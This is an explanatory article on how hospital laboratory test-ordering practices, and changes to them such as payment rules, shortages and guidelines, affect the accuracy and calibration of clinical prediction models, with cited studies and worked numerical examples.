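# How changes in laboratory test ordering affect clinical prediction models

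## Laboratory orders as inputs to prediction models

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will soon have a medical event. Hospitals use these models to warn, for example, that a patient is likely to develop an infection or deteriorate on the ward. Developers train most of them on electronic health records, which contain each patient's orders, results and notes. Laboratory results are common inputs, but a result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. Ordering practices differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model may be used where practices differ from those in its training data.

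A model that warns of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, might use lactate as an input. Lactate tends to build up in the blood when the circulation fails. Suppose doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data measured it mainly in patients who looked seriously ill. The model would learn to associate higher risk with a high lactate, and also with a lactate order, whatever the result. If the hospital then started measuring lactate in every admitted patient, a man admitted for a planned hernia repair would be tested too. The model would raise his estimated risk because he had been tested, even though he was no sicker than the previous year's hernia patients, who were not tested.

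A hospital's ordering practice is the set of written rules and unwritten habits that determine which patients get which tests, and when. Informative ordering means that whether, when and how often clinicians order a test carries information about the patient. The term in many papers is "informative presence" or "informative missingness". A measurement-policy shift is a change in ordering practice while the patients and their diseases stay the same, as in the lactate case. Other terms for this in the literature are "missingness shift" and "clinical presence shift".

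### From a suspicion to a row in the record

Suppose a patient on a ward develops a fever and starts to breathe fast. The doctor suspects an infection, orders a lactate and marks it urgent. A nurse draws the blood, the laboratory analyses it, and the doctor reads the result in the record. According to the review *The brain-to-brain loop concept for laboratory testing 40 years after its introduction*, the pathologist George Lundberg named this route the brain-to-brain loop because it begins when a physician chooses a test and ends when the result reaches that physician.

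What a prediction model gets from the loop is usually one row in a table. The documentation of MIMIC's *labevents* table, part of a research database of hospital records, lists the contents of such a row:

- codes for the patient, the specimen, the type of test and the clinician who ordered it;
- the time of the specimen, and the later time at which the result became available;
- the value, its unit, the normal range and a flag for abnormal results;
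- the priority, either routine or urgent.

Much of the information in laboratory data describes the decision to test rather than the blood. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that a powerful model can use all of this information. It can learn what it means clinically that a test took place on a weekend, or that a particular physician ordered it. They also note that clinicians order many tests because they suspect an abnormal value. The recorded results therefore differ, as a group, from the results that untested patients would have had.

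The specimen time usually comes well before the result is available, so a developer who enters each result at its specimen time trains the model on values that no doctor had yet seen at that time.

A table of laboratory results has no entry for a patient who was never tested, so it doesn't show that the test was not done or why. The gap appears only when a developer rearranges the data into a grid with one row per patient and one column per test, which leaves some cells empty. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of empty cells. A clinician may have ordered the test but the result never reached the system, or the clinician may have thought the test unnecessary. In the second case, the empty cell may well be a sign of good health. Telling the two cases apart can require a search through clinical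 notes and the ordering system.

Laboratory results can be missing for most patients in a dataset. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) examined 707 patients of one US health system. Every patient had a blood pressure reading and only two lacked a body mass index, but more than 99% had no result for creatinine clearance, C-reactive protein or homocysteine, which require specialised laboratory tests. The paper attributes these gaps to clinical judgement, since none of these tests is part of a routine screening panel.

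### Encoding a patient whom nobody tested

Most models require a value for every input. Developers can fill in unmeasured values in several ways, a process called imputation. They can also add inputs that describe the testing itself, such as a missingness indicator (a yes/no input for whether a value was measured), the number of tests, or the time since the last one. The invented patients below are all on the same ward at 18:00. Lactate is in millimoles per litre, the average among tested patients is 2.3, and the developer uses 1.0 as a normal value.

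| Patient | Lactate results so far | Last value, or the average if none | Last value, or a normal value if none | Measured? | Number of tests | Hours since last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 at 08:00, 2.6 at 14:00 | 2.6 | 2.6 | yes | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1.0 at 10:00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes | 1 | 8 |
| C | none: nobody suspected sepsis | 2.3 | 1.0 | no | 0 | none |
| D | none: a doctor ordered it, but the sample went missing | 2.3 | 1.0 | no | 0 | none |

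Patient C is probably the healthiest of the four, but filling in the average gives C a higher lactate than B. The average comes from patients whose doctors were worried about them, and C was not one of them. A normal value suits C better, but it makes C identical to B and may be badly wrong for D, whose doctor was worried enough to order the test. Only the last three columns distinguish B from C, and no column distinguishes C from D.

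Leaving out those last three columns does not fully hide whether lactate was ordered. The average that replaces a missing result has more decimal places (2.3174, for instance) than laboratories report for lactate, so a flexible model can treat that exact number as a label for "not tested".

If the hospital starts testing everyone and C's result comes back as 1.0 at 10:00, C's row in the table becomes identical to B's. The model learned what to predict for such a row from patients like B, in whom a doctor had seen some cause for concern.

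Systems built for hospital use make different choices here. VC-SEPS, a sepsis model approved for general wards in South Korea, carries the last value forward and assumes a normal value where there is no earlier one, according to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Potential of an AI-Driven Deep Learning Model*. COMPOSER, a sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, also carries values forward but fills the remaining gaps with averages. It then lets old results fade. The model multiplies each one by a weight

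f = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24))),

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns separately for each variable. A fresh result has a weight of 1. With α equal to 1, the weight is about 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. Because COMPOSER first rescales every variable so that its average is zero, a fading result drifts towards the average. The designers wanted the model to know how old a result was without letting it exploit the link between frequent testing and severe illness, since that link depends on each hospital's routines.

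Developers of published models often do not report how they handled missing data. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models for one hospital infection, in which the developers of 11 reported neither how much data was missing nor what they did about it.

### Measures of performance

Five measures come up throughout the literature on these models.

- AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
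- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. It depends on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the model's flags that are true cases. It falls when the outcome becomes rarer, even if the model works as well as before.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, and it is informative when the outcome is rare. A model with no predictive ability scores the outcome's prevalence, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) notes, so the same AUPRC can be poor for a common outcome and good for a rare one.
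- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about one in ten has the outcome. AUROC cannot detect a fault here, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking as it was.

The same model can look strong on one measure and weak on another. In 7,715 patients with pneumonia, Lee and colleagues found that VC-SEPS had an AUROC of 0.870 and a sensitivity of 76.7%, but an AUPRC of only 0.133. The AUPRC is presumably low because sepsis seldom begins within four hours of any given moment. NEWS, a conventional bedside score, had an AUPRC of 0.024.

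Results for the sepsis model COMPOSER in two emergency departments show why AUROC alone is not enough to evaluate a model at a new hospital. At the same alarm threshold, positive predictive value was 20.1% at the hospital where Shashikumar and colleagues trained the model and 13.4% at the other. Sensitivity fell from 78.1% to 70.5%, while the AUROC, adapted for repeated alarms, fell only from 0.945 to 0.938. Sepsis was rarer at the second hospital, which explains some of the lower positive predictive value but not the lower sensitivity.

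Gao and colleagues also used AUROC to compare ways of encoding missing values. They predicted bloodstream infection within seven days, using 30,862 episodes in which patients at University Hospitals Leuven had a central venous catheter. Missingness indicators, with a fixed value in the empty cells, reached an average AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling the cells with the median or most common value reached 0.776, and estimating missing values by regression on the patient's other data reached 0.768. These differences are small, and they come from random splits of the same two years of records, so ordering practice was the same in training and testing. Indicators are most useful under those conditions, and Gao and colleagues warn that a change in clinical practice can make them unreliable. One of their model's inputs concerned the drug ciclosporin, which the hospital's doctors rarely ordered after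 2017.

### Why ordering practice changes

Clinical guidelines can change when and why clinicians order tests. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest measuring lactate in adults with possible, probable or definite sepsis, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Their advice on procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, poses a greater problem for prediction models. They suggest not using it to decide whether to start antibiotics, but using it to help decide when to stop if the right duration is unclear. In a hospital that adopts this advice, procalcitonin orders would move from the first hours of a suspected infection to the end of its treatment. The number of orders might hardly change, but the typical patient tested would be recovering rather than falling ill.

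Hospitals also run their own programmes, which can increase or reduce testing. *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department* reports that after one such programme, staff measured lactate in 72.9% of cases, up from 46.2%, and repeated the measurement in 43.3%, up from 16.4%. Other programmes try to cut unnecessary tests, and one reduced blood cultures, which look for microbes in the bloodstream, by 21% on medical wards.

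Shortages can have the same effect within days. In June 2024 a major manufacturer ran short of blood culture bottles. Doern, Whitman and colleagues (2025), in *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts*, describe how a health system in Virginia responded with messages to staff and a new order screen that made clinicians state whether the patient's risk was high or low. Cultures fell from 140.4 to 90.4 a day, and in the main emergency department the share that were positive rose from 10.2% to 19.5%. An order had become a stronger sign of infection than before, the reverse of the lactate case. The share of patients with only a single culture also rose, from 17% to 36%, which would affect any model that uses test counts. These figures cover only the first few weeks, but Brown, Spivak and colleagues (2026), in *P-2052. From Challenge to Opportunity*, report a 52.2% fall in weekly cultures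 at the University of Utah's hospitals during the same shortage.

Changing the order screen can affect test ordering more than appealing to clinicians. Many hospitals use order sets, ready-made groups of orders that a doctor signs together, and adding a test to a set changes who gets it without anyone considering the individual patient. *Leveraging the electronic health records to mitigate the effects of a nation-wide shortage* reports that, at one health system, messages from leaders reduced use from 300–400 culture bottles a day to about 250, and a change to the order screen then reduced it to about 80. Part of that drop came from using fewer bottles per patient, because the new screen directed almost all orders to a single bottle.

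Epidemics change both the tests that clinicians order and the patients they treat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals tested every admitted patient for the virus, including people admitted for unrelated problems such as a broken hip. At the same time, they treated many patients with a disease that did not appear in any earlier records. If a model performed poorly in those months, the change in testing may not have been the only cause.

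### Lactate testing under a payment rule

Payment rules are the best-documented example. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, began requiring hospitals to report whether they followed a set of steps for severe sepsis known as SEP-1. The steps include measuring lactate within three hours and repeating the test if the first result is above 2.0. SEP-1 results now also affect hospitals' Medicare payments. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) lists SEP-1 as one of six measures in a safety category that carries a quarter of the weight in Medicare's payment adjustment for October 2025 to September 2026.

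*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covers 117,510 adults with suspected sepsis in 114 US hospitals. The share who had a lactate measurement within 24 hours of arrival rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% four years later. A missingness indicator for lactate would therefore have marked the value as present for about 22 more of every 100 such patients.

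The patients changed little. The median organ failure score was 4 both before and after the rule, and the share who died in hospital or were discharged to hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. The rule's effect was close to a pure measurement-policy shift, but not entirely one, because skin infections fell from 8.8% to 3.5% of cases. It was also a smaller shift than testing every admission would be, because all of these patients had at least a suspected infection. Among those tested, the median highest lactate was 2.0 before the rule and 2.1 after, so the extra tests do not seem to have gone to much healthier people.

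It is less clear how much of the rise the rule caused, because testing was already increasing before October 2015. Rhee and colleagues found a significant jump at that point only in the simpler of their two statistical models, which assumed that the underlying trend stayed the same. A prediction model in one of those hospitals would have received the extra lactate results whatever their cause.

Rhee and colleagues left lactate out of their definition of suspected sepsis, although SEP-1 counts a level above 2.0 as a sign of organ failure. Lactate testing was increasing, so including it would have made more patients meet the definition each year simply because clinicians were measuring it more often.

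## Why the ordering of a test predicts illness

A test order predicts illness partly because it reflects the patient's visible condition. Suppose a nurse records a temperature of 39.4 °C and a fast pulse, and the doctor responds by ordering a lactate test. A model that already has the temperature and pulse gains little from adding the order.

An order can also reflect a judgement that the clinician has not recorded. Suppose a second patient has the same temperature and pulse, but his skin is mottled and his wife says he seems confused. If the doctor orders a lactate test before recording the mottling or confusion, the order is the only trace of them in the data.

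Some tests are also ordered as a matter of routine. Many wards take blood from every patient before the morning round, and an order set may include lactate whatever the reason for admission. Such an order reflects no opinion about the individual patient, though it may show that the patient is in hospital rather than at a clinic. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) lists other influences that have little to do with the patient, such as the doctor's years of experience and attitude to uncertainty, and the hospital's resources.

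A test order looks much the same in the laboratory table whatever the reason for it. A model therefore learns an average association between the order and the outcome, which depends on how often each reason applied in the training data.

### Orders and survival at two Boston hospitals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured informative ordering on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They took 669,452 patients who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked whether the records showed them alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared the survival of patients who were given the test with that of patients who were not, adjusting for age, sex and race but ignoring the test result.

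Having had the test was significantly related to survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gases had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. An order can therefore be a sign of good health if mostly healthy people get the test.

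Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. The timing inputs were the hour of the day, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same type, the time between the two. They could run this comparison for 210 tests. For 36 of them, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

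The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection, among other things, shows how large the effect of timing can be. The table gives three-year survival.

| Normal result | Abnormally low result | Abnormally high result |
|---|---|---|
| 85.4% if tested at 4 am | 93.0% if tested at 4 pm | 91.4% if tested at 4 pm |
| 87.8% if tested on a Sunday | 87.4% if tested on a Wednesday | 88.8% if tested on a Wednesday |
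| 78.9% if tested less than a day after the previous count | 97.4% if tested a year or more after it | 95.3% if tested a year or more after it |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also much more common among inpatients, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the association between the hour of the test and survival.

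Much of the advantage of timing came from repeated tests. The interval since the previous test was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the result's value (56) and the hour (47). A separate comparison used only one test per patient, so it had no interval, and results and timing predicted about equally well. The value or its abnormal flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday for 118. Lactate's result, for example, predicted survival better than its timing, although the two together predicted it better than either alone.

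These figures show how common informative ordering is, but they probably overstate what an order would add to a model used in practice. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking. In such a model, an order for a tumour marker can act as a proxy for a cancer diagnosis that a fuller model would already include. Some laboratory values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test does not reflect hospital routine alone.

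### Sicker patients have more results

Showing that sicker patients have more tests requires a measure of sickness that does not come from the amount of data in the record. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the physical status class that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for one whose disease is a constant threat to life. To assign it, the anaesthetist can consult the record but also examines the patient and can talk to the family.

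Among 10,000 patients at three New York hospitals, those in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthetic as those in class 1, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, type of admission and whether it was an emergency. The ratio was 1.47 for class 2 and 3.38 for class 3.

Their data also contain a clear example of testing that has little to do with severe illness. Patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category averaged 6.3 days with results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the heart and circulation, probably because antenatal care includes scheduled blood tests. A model that used the number of testing days but not pregnancy status would overestimate the risk for these women.

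More recent data show the same tendency in a group that was not limited to people about to have a procedure. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) used the records of 297,861 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. Of these participants, 33,088 developed functional impairment. Albumin results were missing for 32.1% of those who developed impairment and 51.4% of those who did not. For haemoglobin, the figures were 21.3% and 37.0%.

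### What an order adds to other data

A more demanding test is whether orders still help a model that already has the patient's vital signs. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tried this with VC-MAES, a commercial early-warning model for general wards that predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within six hours. The data covered 6,039 admissions to a South Korean hospital, of which 217 (3.6%) ended in such an event. Lactate was missing for only 7.4% of the patients who had an event, but for more than 80% of the others.

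Two experimental models used the same design as VC-MAES. The first received only age and five vital signs (systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature) and reached an AUROC of 0.831. The second also received a yes/no input for whether a doctor had ordered laboratory tests, but none of the results, and reached 0.849.

The gain of 0.018 is modest, and it might be smaller in a better model. VC-MAES itself reached 0.896 when Sim and colleagues gave it the same age and vital signs, with normal values in place of everything else, so the experimental models had not made full use of those inputs. About 64% of the admissions were to obstetrics and gynaecology, where doctors probably order fewer tests and serious deterioration is probably rarer than in internal medicine. The yes/no input may therefore have helped partly by reflecting the patient's department, which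 neither model received.

The benefit also depends on what the model predicts and when. Singh and colleagues added a missingness indicator for every variable to intensive care models. When the models had each patient's whole record, the indicators raised average precision (equivalent to AUPRC) from 0.493 to 0.511 for death in hospital and from 0.173 to 0.368 for length of stay. The larger gain for length of stay is not surprising, because the decision to keep testing a patient has much in common with the decision to keep the patient in hospital.

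For sepsis, adding the indicators raised average precision from 0.537 to 0.547 when the model used the whole record. But when the model predicted sepsis every hour, using only data up to that hour, the indicators led to earlier detection and more false alarms, and AUROC was 0.9% lower than without them. Both evaluations used the same second hospital. Part of the benefit with the whole record may have come from tests that doctors ordered after they had recognised the sepsis.

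### Separating test results from testing patterns

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) checked whether their model relied on the amount of testing or on tests that belong to the work-up of the illness itself. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a hospital in Munich. It used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in the patient's record within the next two years.

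The inputs were 39 routine tests, most of which laboratories run in fixed panels, so a sodium result usually means that a doctor ordered a standard panel rather than that the doctor suspected a sodium problem. Lübberstedt and colleagues also averaged repeat tests from the same day, because a doctor who repeats a test within hours is usually worried.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model that received only the number of measurements, the period they covered, and the patient's age and sex. Its AUROC, averaged over the complications, was 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. It therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.5), even though it received no laboratory values. Some of that improvement may come from age and sex.

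A second control suggests that the transformer nevertheless relied mainly on the results. The researchers shuffled the tests, so that the haemoglobin column might contain potassium values. This left the amount of testing unchanged, but the average AUROC fell to 0.57. Very ill patients tend to have both more tests and worse results, so testing patterns can predict well on their own and still add little once the results are known.

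To deal with tests that were part of a diagnosis, Lübberstedt and colleagues removed cases in which the complication appeared within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of the last laboratory data. With a 90-day gap, the AUROC for death was 0.696, compared with 0.697 without a gap. For the other seven groups of complications, it fell by between 0.030 (myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders) and 0.062 (bacterial infections). The lowest AUROC was 0.589, for type 2 diabetes.

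Some of the decline comes from losing patients whom the model could properly have identified in advance, rather than from excluding diagnostic tests. Of the kidney disease cases removed with the 90-day gap, 42% had a further episode later. However, a gap does not remove all informative ordering, because a patient whose doctors have been worried for a year will have had frequent tests throughout that year.

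### How imputed values reveal missing tests

An imputed average can become a label for "not tested" in a prediction model. In an invented example, a developer builds a model whose only input is lactate. Of 1,000 ward patients, 300 had a lactate test. Their results average 2.3174, and the developer enters that number for the other 700.

| Lactate in the data | Patients | Deteriorated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
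| 2.3 or lower, measured | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2.3174, filled in | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| 2.4 or higher, measured | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A decision tree divides patients by a series of cut-points, each placed where it best separates high risk from low risk. Here the first cut falls at 2.36, between the filled-in value and the next measured value. The 100 patients above it have a risk of 40%, and the 900 below it have a risk of 3.8%. The second cut, at 2.31, divides those 900 into 200 patients with a risk of 10% and 700 with a risk of 2%.

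The finished tree predicts a risk of 10% for a lactate of 2.3 or lower, 2% for a lactate between 2.31 and 2.36, and 40% for anything higher. The risk is lowest in the narrow middle band because that band contains only untested patients, not for any physiological reason. The splits on either side of it therefore act, in effect, as a missingness indicator.

Filling in a normal value of 1.0 makes untested patients slightly harder to distinguish, because some tested patients really have that result. Suppose 20 tested patients have a lactate of exactly 1.0, and 2 of them deteriorate. Together with the untested patients, they form a group of 720 with an overall risk of 2.2%. Cuts at 0.95 and 1.05 isolate this group, so the 20 tested patients receive the same low estimate as everyone else in it, although their own risk was 10%.

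Other ways of filling in missing values can also reveal which tests were not done. If a developer fills each hour with the last result, a lactate that stays at exactly 2.6 for nine hours shows that nobody has repeated the test. If a statistical model predicts each missing value from the patient's other data, the predictions usually vary less than real results do. Tests from the same panel also tend to be missing together, and several filled-in values in one row are easier to recognise than one.

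According to *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026), filled-in values hide whether a test was ordered if and only if they have the same distribution as the measured values. If the developer instead enters a code such as −1 for "not measured", the lactate column reveals whether each patient's test was ordered. Even filled-in values that meet the condition could be recognisable in combination with other inputs, for example if a high lactate appears next to an entirely normal pulse and blood pressure.

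Meeting the condition can also make predictions worse, because it gives untested patients the results of patients whose doctors were worried. Sim and colleagues did something similar with VC-MAES when they replaced the normal values with random values near the average of the measured ones, drawn separately for patients with and without an event. AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.883. The average risk score of patients without an event rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, while the average for patients with an event hardly changed.

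The researchers attribute the fall to the loss of information about ordering. That is plausible, but VC-MAES was built to have missing values filled in with normal ones, so any other method would probably have reduced its performance somewhat. Multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the other variables, gave an even lower AUROC of 0.827.

The condition is also relevant to the Munich cancer model. A separate neural network filled every gap in its data, and the model received an indicator that marked every value as present. Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model could not recover which tests doctors had ordered, only the number and spacing of testing days. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the network's estimates for rarely measured tests are likely to vary less than real results.

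The imputation seems to have mattered little in Munich, where retraining the model without it changed the median AUROC by only 0.001. On two outside datasets, the retrained model did worse by 0.021 and 0.015.

### Why the two contributions cannot be fully separated

A model's accuracy can come from laboratory values and from the decision to order them. Shahin and colleagues prove that no analysis of a single dataset can determine each one's share when doctors order a test because they suspect an abnormal result. This is because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been. For example, their lactate might have been normal throughout, or some might have had a raised lactate that their doctors missed. Both possibilities fit the recorded data equally well, but they imply different things about how informative lactate is.

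In a small numerical example, Shahin and colleagues constructed two populations with identical records, but lactate and the ordering decision together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one and 0.556 bits in the other. More records of the same kind would not show which population they came from, but testing every patient would.

The proof does not undermine the AUROC comparisons in the studies above, which measure how well a model predicts from the data it receives. But it does mean that the gap between 0.649 and 0.734 in the cancer study does not show how much of the prediction comes from biology and how much from care.

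### Models trained on sequences of record events

Many newer models process a patient's record as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sequence of words, instead of using a grid with one column per test. An event might consist of a code for a lactate test, a time and a value. The sequence has no empty cells to fill, but each event is there because someone tested or treated the patient. Such models can learn the care process directly, and recent experiments indicate that they do.

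In *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of events from MIMIC-IV, a version of the MIMIC research database, and then removed parts of each event. When they removed the values, leaving an ordered list of what staff had done, the models were not significantly worse at predicting readmission within 30 days. The models did get worse at predicting death, so for that outcome they had also learned something from the results. The events include treatments such as infusions as well as tests, so the experiment does not isolate laboratory ordering.

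Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MILM*. They trained a large language model on the first 24 hours of intensive care stays, in two stages. In the first stage, they withheld every laboratory value and the text of every clinical note, leaving only the type and time of each record, such as a glucose test after 0.88 hours, an anion gap after 3.80 hours and a radiology note after 4.00 hours. The model learned to predict death in hospital and length of stay from these lists. In the second stage, they restored the values and the note text.

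Chung and colleagues' two-stage model had the best average performance across their datasets, ahead of the same language model trained on complete records from the start. They designed the first stage because they expected a model given values and long notes to neglect the subtler signal in the timing. The comparison suggests that training only on complete records leaves some of that signal unused.

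They also tested what happens when some results are still pending at the time of prediction, as they often are in hospitals. A developer can drop the pending tests or keep them in the sequence without a value. Keeping them improved the two-stage model's predictions of death in MIMIC-IV, because the model used the fact that a doctor had ordered each test, even without its result.

A language model can also comment on missing tests in its written answer. In an example from *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025), researchers asked a model to assess a heart patient's risk of death and added an instruction meant to steer its reasoning. The model wrote that nobody had measured the patient's neutrophils and lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell, and that this might reflect "clinical stability or lack of active infection". A doctor might well reason the same way,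 but a model's written explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its estimate.

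## What a change in ordering practice does to a prediction

A model that learned from test orders stays accurate only while clinicians order tests for much the same reasons as before. To work out what happens when those reasons change, we need a more exact definition of a measurement-policy shift.

Let Y be the disease, O the decision to order a test, and L the result that the test would give, whether or not anyone orders it. X stands for everything else about the patient that might influence the clinician, recorded or not. The probability of any combination of these is a product:

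P(X, L, Y, O) = P(X, L, Y) × P(O | X, L, Y).

P(X, L, Y) describes the patients, including what their blood contains. The ordering practice is P(O | X, L, Y), the chance that a patient in a given condition gets the test. A measurement-policy shift changes P(O | X, L, Y) but not P(X, L, Y).

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, use a similar definition that also covers the time between tests. Their definition allows testing to affect the outcome, as long as that effect stays the same. For example, a high lactate may lead a doctor to start treatment sooner. A hospital that tests more may then have fewer patients who deteriorate, so the shift is not in testing alone.

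### Changes that look similar in the data

A change in patient mix alters P(X, L, Y). A hospital that opens a cancer unit will run more blood tests even if every doctor orders tests as before. Patient mix and ordering can also change together. In the Boston intensive care data that Jeanselme and colleagues used, patients who later did well had fewer kinds of test if they arrived at a weekend, and weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes.

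A harder case arises when the dataset includes only patients who had the test. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) discusses the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease. One version needs a urine albumin result. Doctors often order this test only when they see a clinical reason, and researchers often validate that version only in patients who have the result. If a clinic began testing everyone with kidney disease, the average patient in the dataset would probably be healthier, even though the clinic was treating the same people. Researchers would see this measurement-policy shift as a change in patient mix.

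A new assay, or laboratory method, changes L. The same blood gives a different number, while the decision to test stays the same. But a new method can also change how doctors order the test. High-sensitivity troponin assays detect very small amounts of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and they allow doctors to rule out a heart attack with two samples taken about an hour apart. A hospital that adopts such an assay may see different values and more closely spaced repeat tests starting in the same week.

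A new diagnostic code changes the label that developers use for Y without changing the disease or how clinicians order tests. Coding and ordering can change at the same time. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new edition of the international disease codes, and SEP-1 took effect. If a sepsis model took its outcomes from those codes, the timing of any drop in accuracy could not have shown whether the new codes or SEP-1's testing rule caused it. Some diagnoses also depend on the test itself, so more testing produces more recorded cases.

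When a data feed breaks, clinicians order tests as usual but the results don't reach the record, so a missing result no longer suggests that clinicians weren't worried enough to order the test. Changes in clerical routine are harder to classify. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Adding a question to the intake form would quickly raise the recorded share without changing what clinicians order. The paper still treats this as a missingness shift, because the patients stay the same while the chance that a fact reaches the record changes.

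### A worked example with 10,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are ill. Doctors order a lactate test for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the well ones, guided by signs they do not record. They test 800 ill patients and 1,800 well ones. A model whose only input is whether the test was ordered learns a risk of 31% for tested patients (800 of 2,600) and 2.7% for untested patients (200 of 7,400).

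Whether the test was ordered, used as the only predictor of illness, has an AUROC of 0.80. If one ill and one well patient are drawn at random, there is a 64% chance that only the ill patient had the test and a 32% chance that both or neither did, which is a tie and counts as half.

Such testing rates are plausible for lactate, since Sim and colleagues found an even wider gap on South Korean wards.

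Suppose the hospital adds lactate to its admission order set, so that doctors test 95% of the ill and 90% of the well. Or suppose a shortage halves both of the original rates, to 40% and 10%. In both cases the model is unchanged and raises an alert for any patient with a predicted risk above 20%.

| | Original practice | Broad testing | Half as much testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients tested (of 1,000) | 800 | 950 | 400 |
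| Well patients tested (of 9,000) | 1,800 | 8,100 | 900 |
| True risk if tested | 31% | 10.5% | 31% |
| True risk if untested | 2.7% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| AUROC of the order | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Alerts | 2,600 | 9,050 | 1,300 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| Average predicted risk (true risk: 10%) | 10% | 28% | 6.4% |

With broad testing, the model still predicts 31% for every tested patient, about three times the true risk. Alerts rise from 2,600 to 9,050, and false alerts from 1,800 to 8,100. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients flagged, also rises, so a hospital that tracked only this measure would conclude that the model was working better. Retraining would correct the risk estimates to 10.5% for tested patients and 5.3% for untested patients, but the AUROC would remain at 0.525 because a test order now provides almost no information about the patient.

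Halving the testing rates instead makes the model miss 600 of the 1,000 ill patients, up from 200. The risk for tested patients is still 31%, so the alerts are as reliable as before, and a hospital that checked only positive predictive value would not detect the problem. A data feed that lost half of all results at random would produce the same counts, but the remedy would be to repair the feed.

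Clinicians in a real shortage may be more selective than this. During the Virginia shortage, the share of blood cultures that were positive rose, which suggests that clinicians mainly dropped the cultures least likely to be positive.

The odds of illness show why the two changes have such different effects. The odds are 1 to 9 before it is known whether a test was ordered. An order multiplies them by the testing rate among the ill divided by the rate among the well. This ratio is 80/20 = 4 under the original practice and 40/10 = 4 after the halving, but only 95/90 = 1.06 with broad testing. If no test is ordered, the odds are multiplied by the untested share of the ill divided by the untested share of the well, which is 20/80 = 0.25 originally, 60/90 = 0.67 after the halving and 5/10 = 0.5 with broad testing. Only testing rates of 80% among the ill and 20% among the well give both 4 and 0.25,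 so any other pair of rates makes at least one of the model's two predictions wrong.

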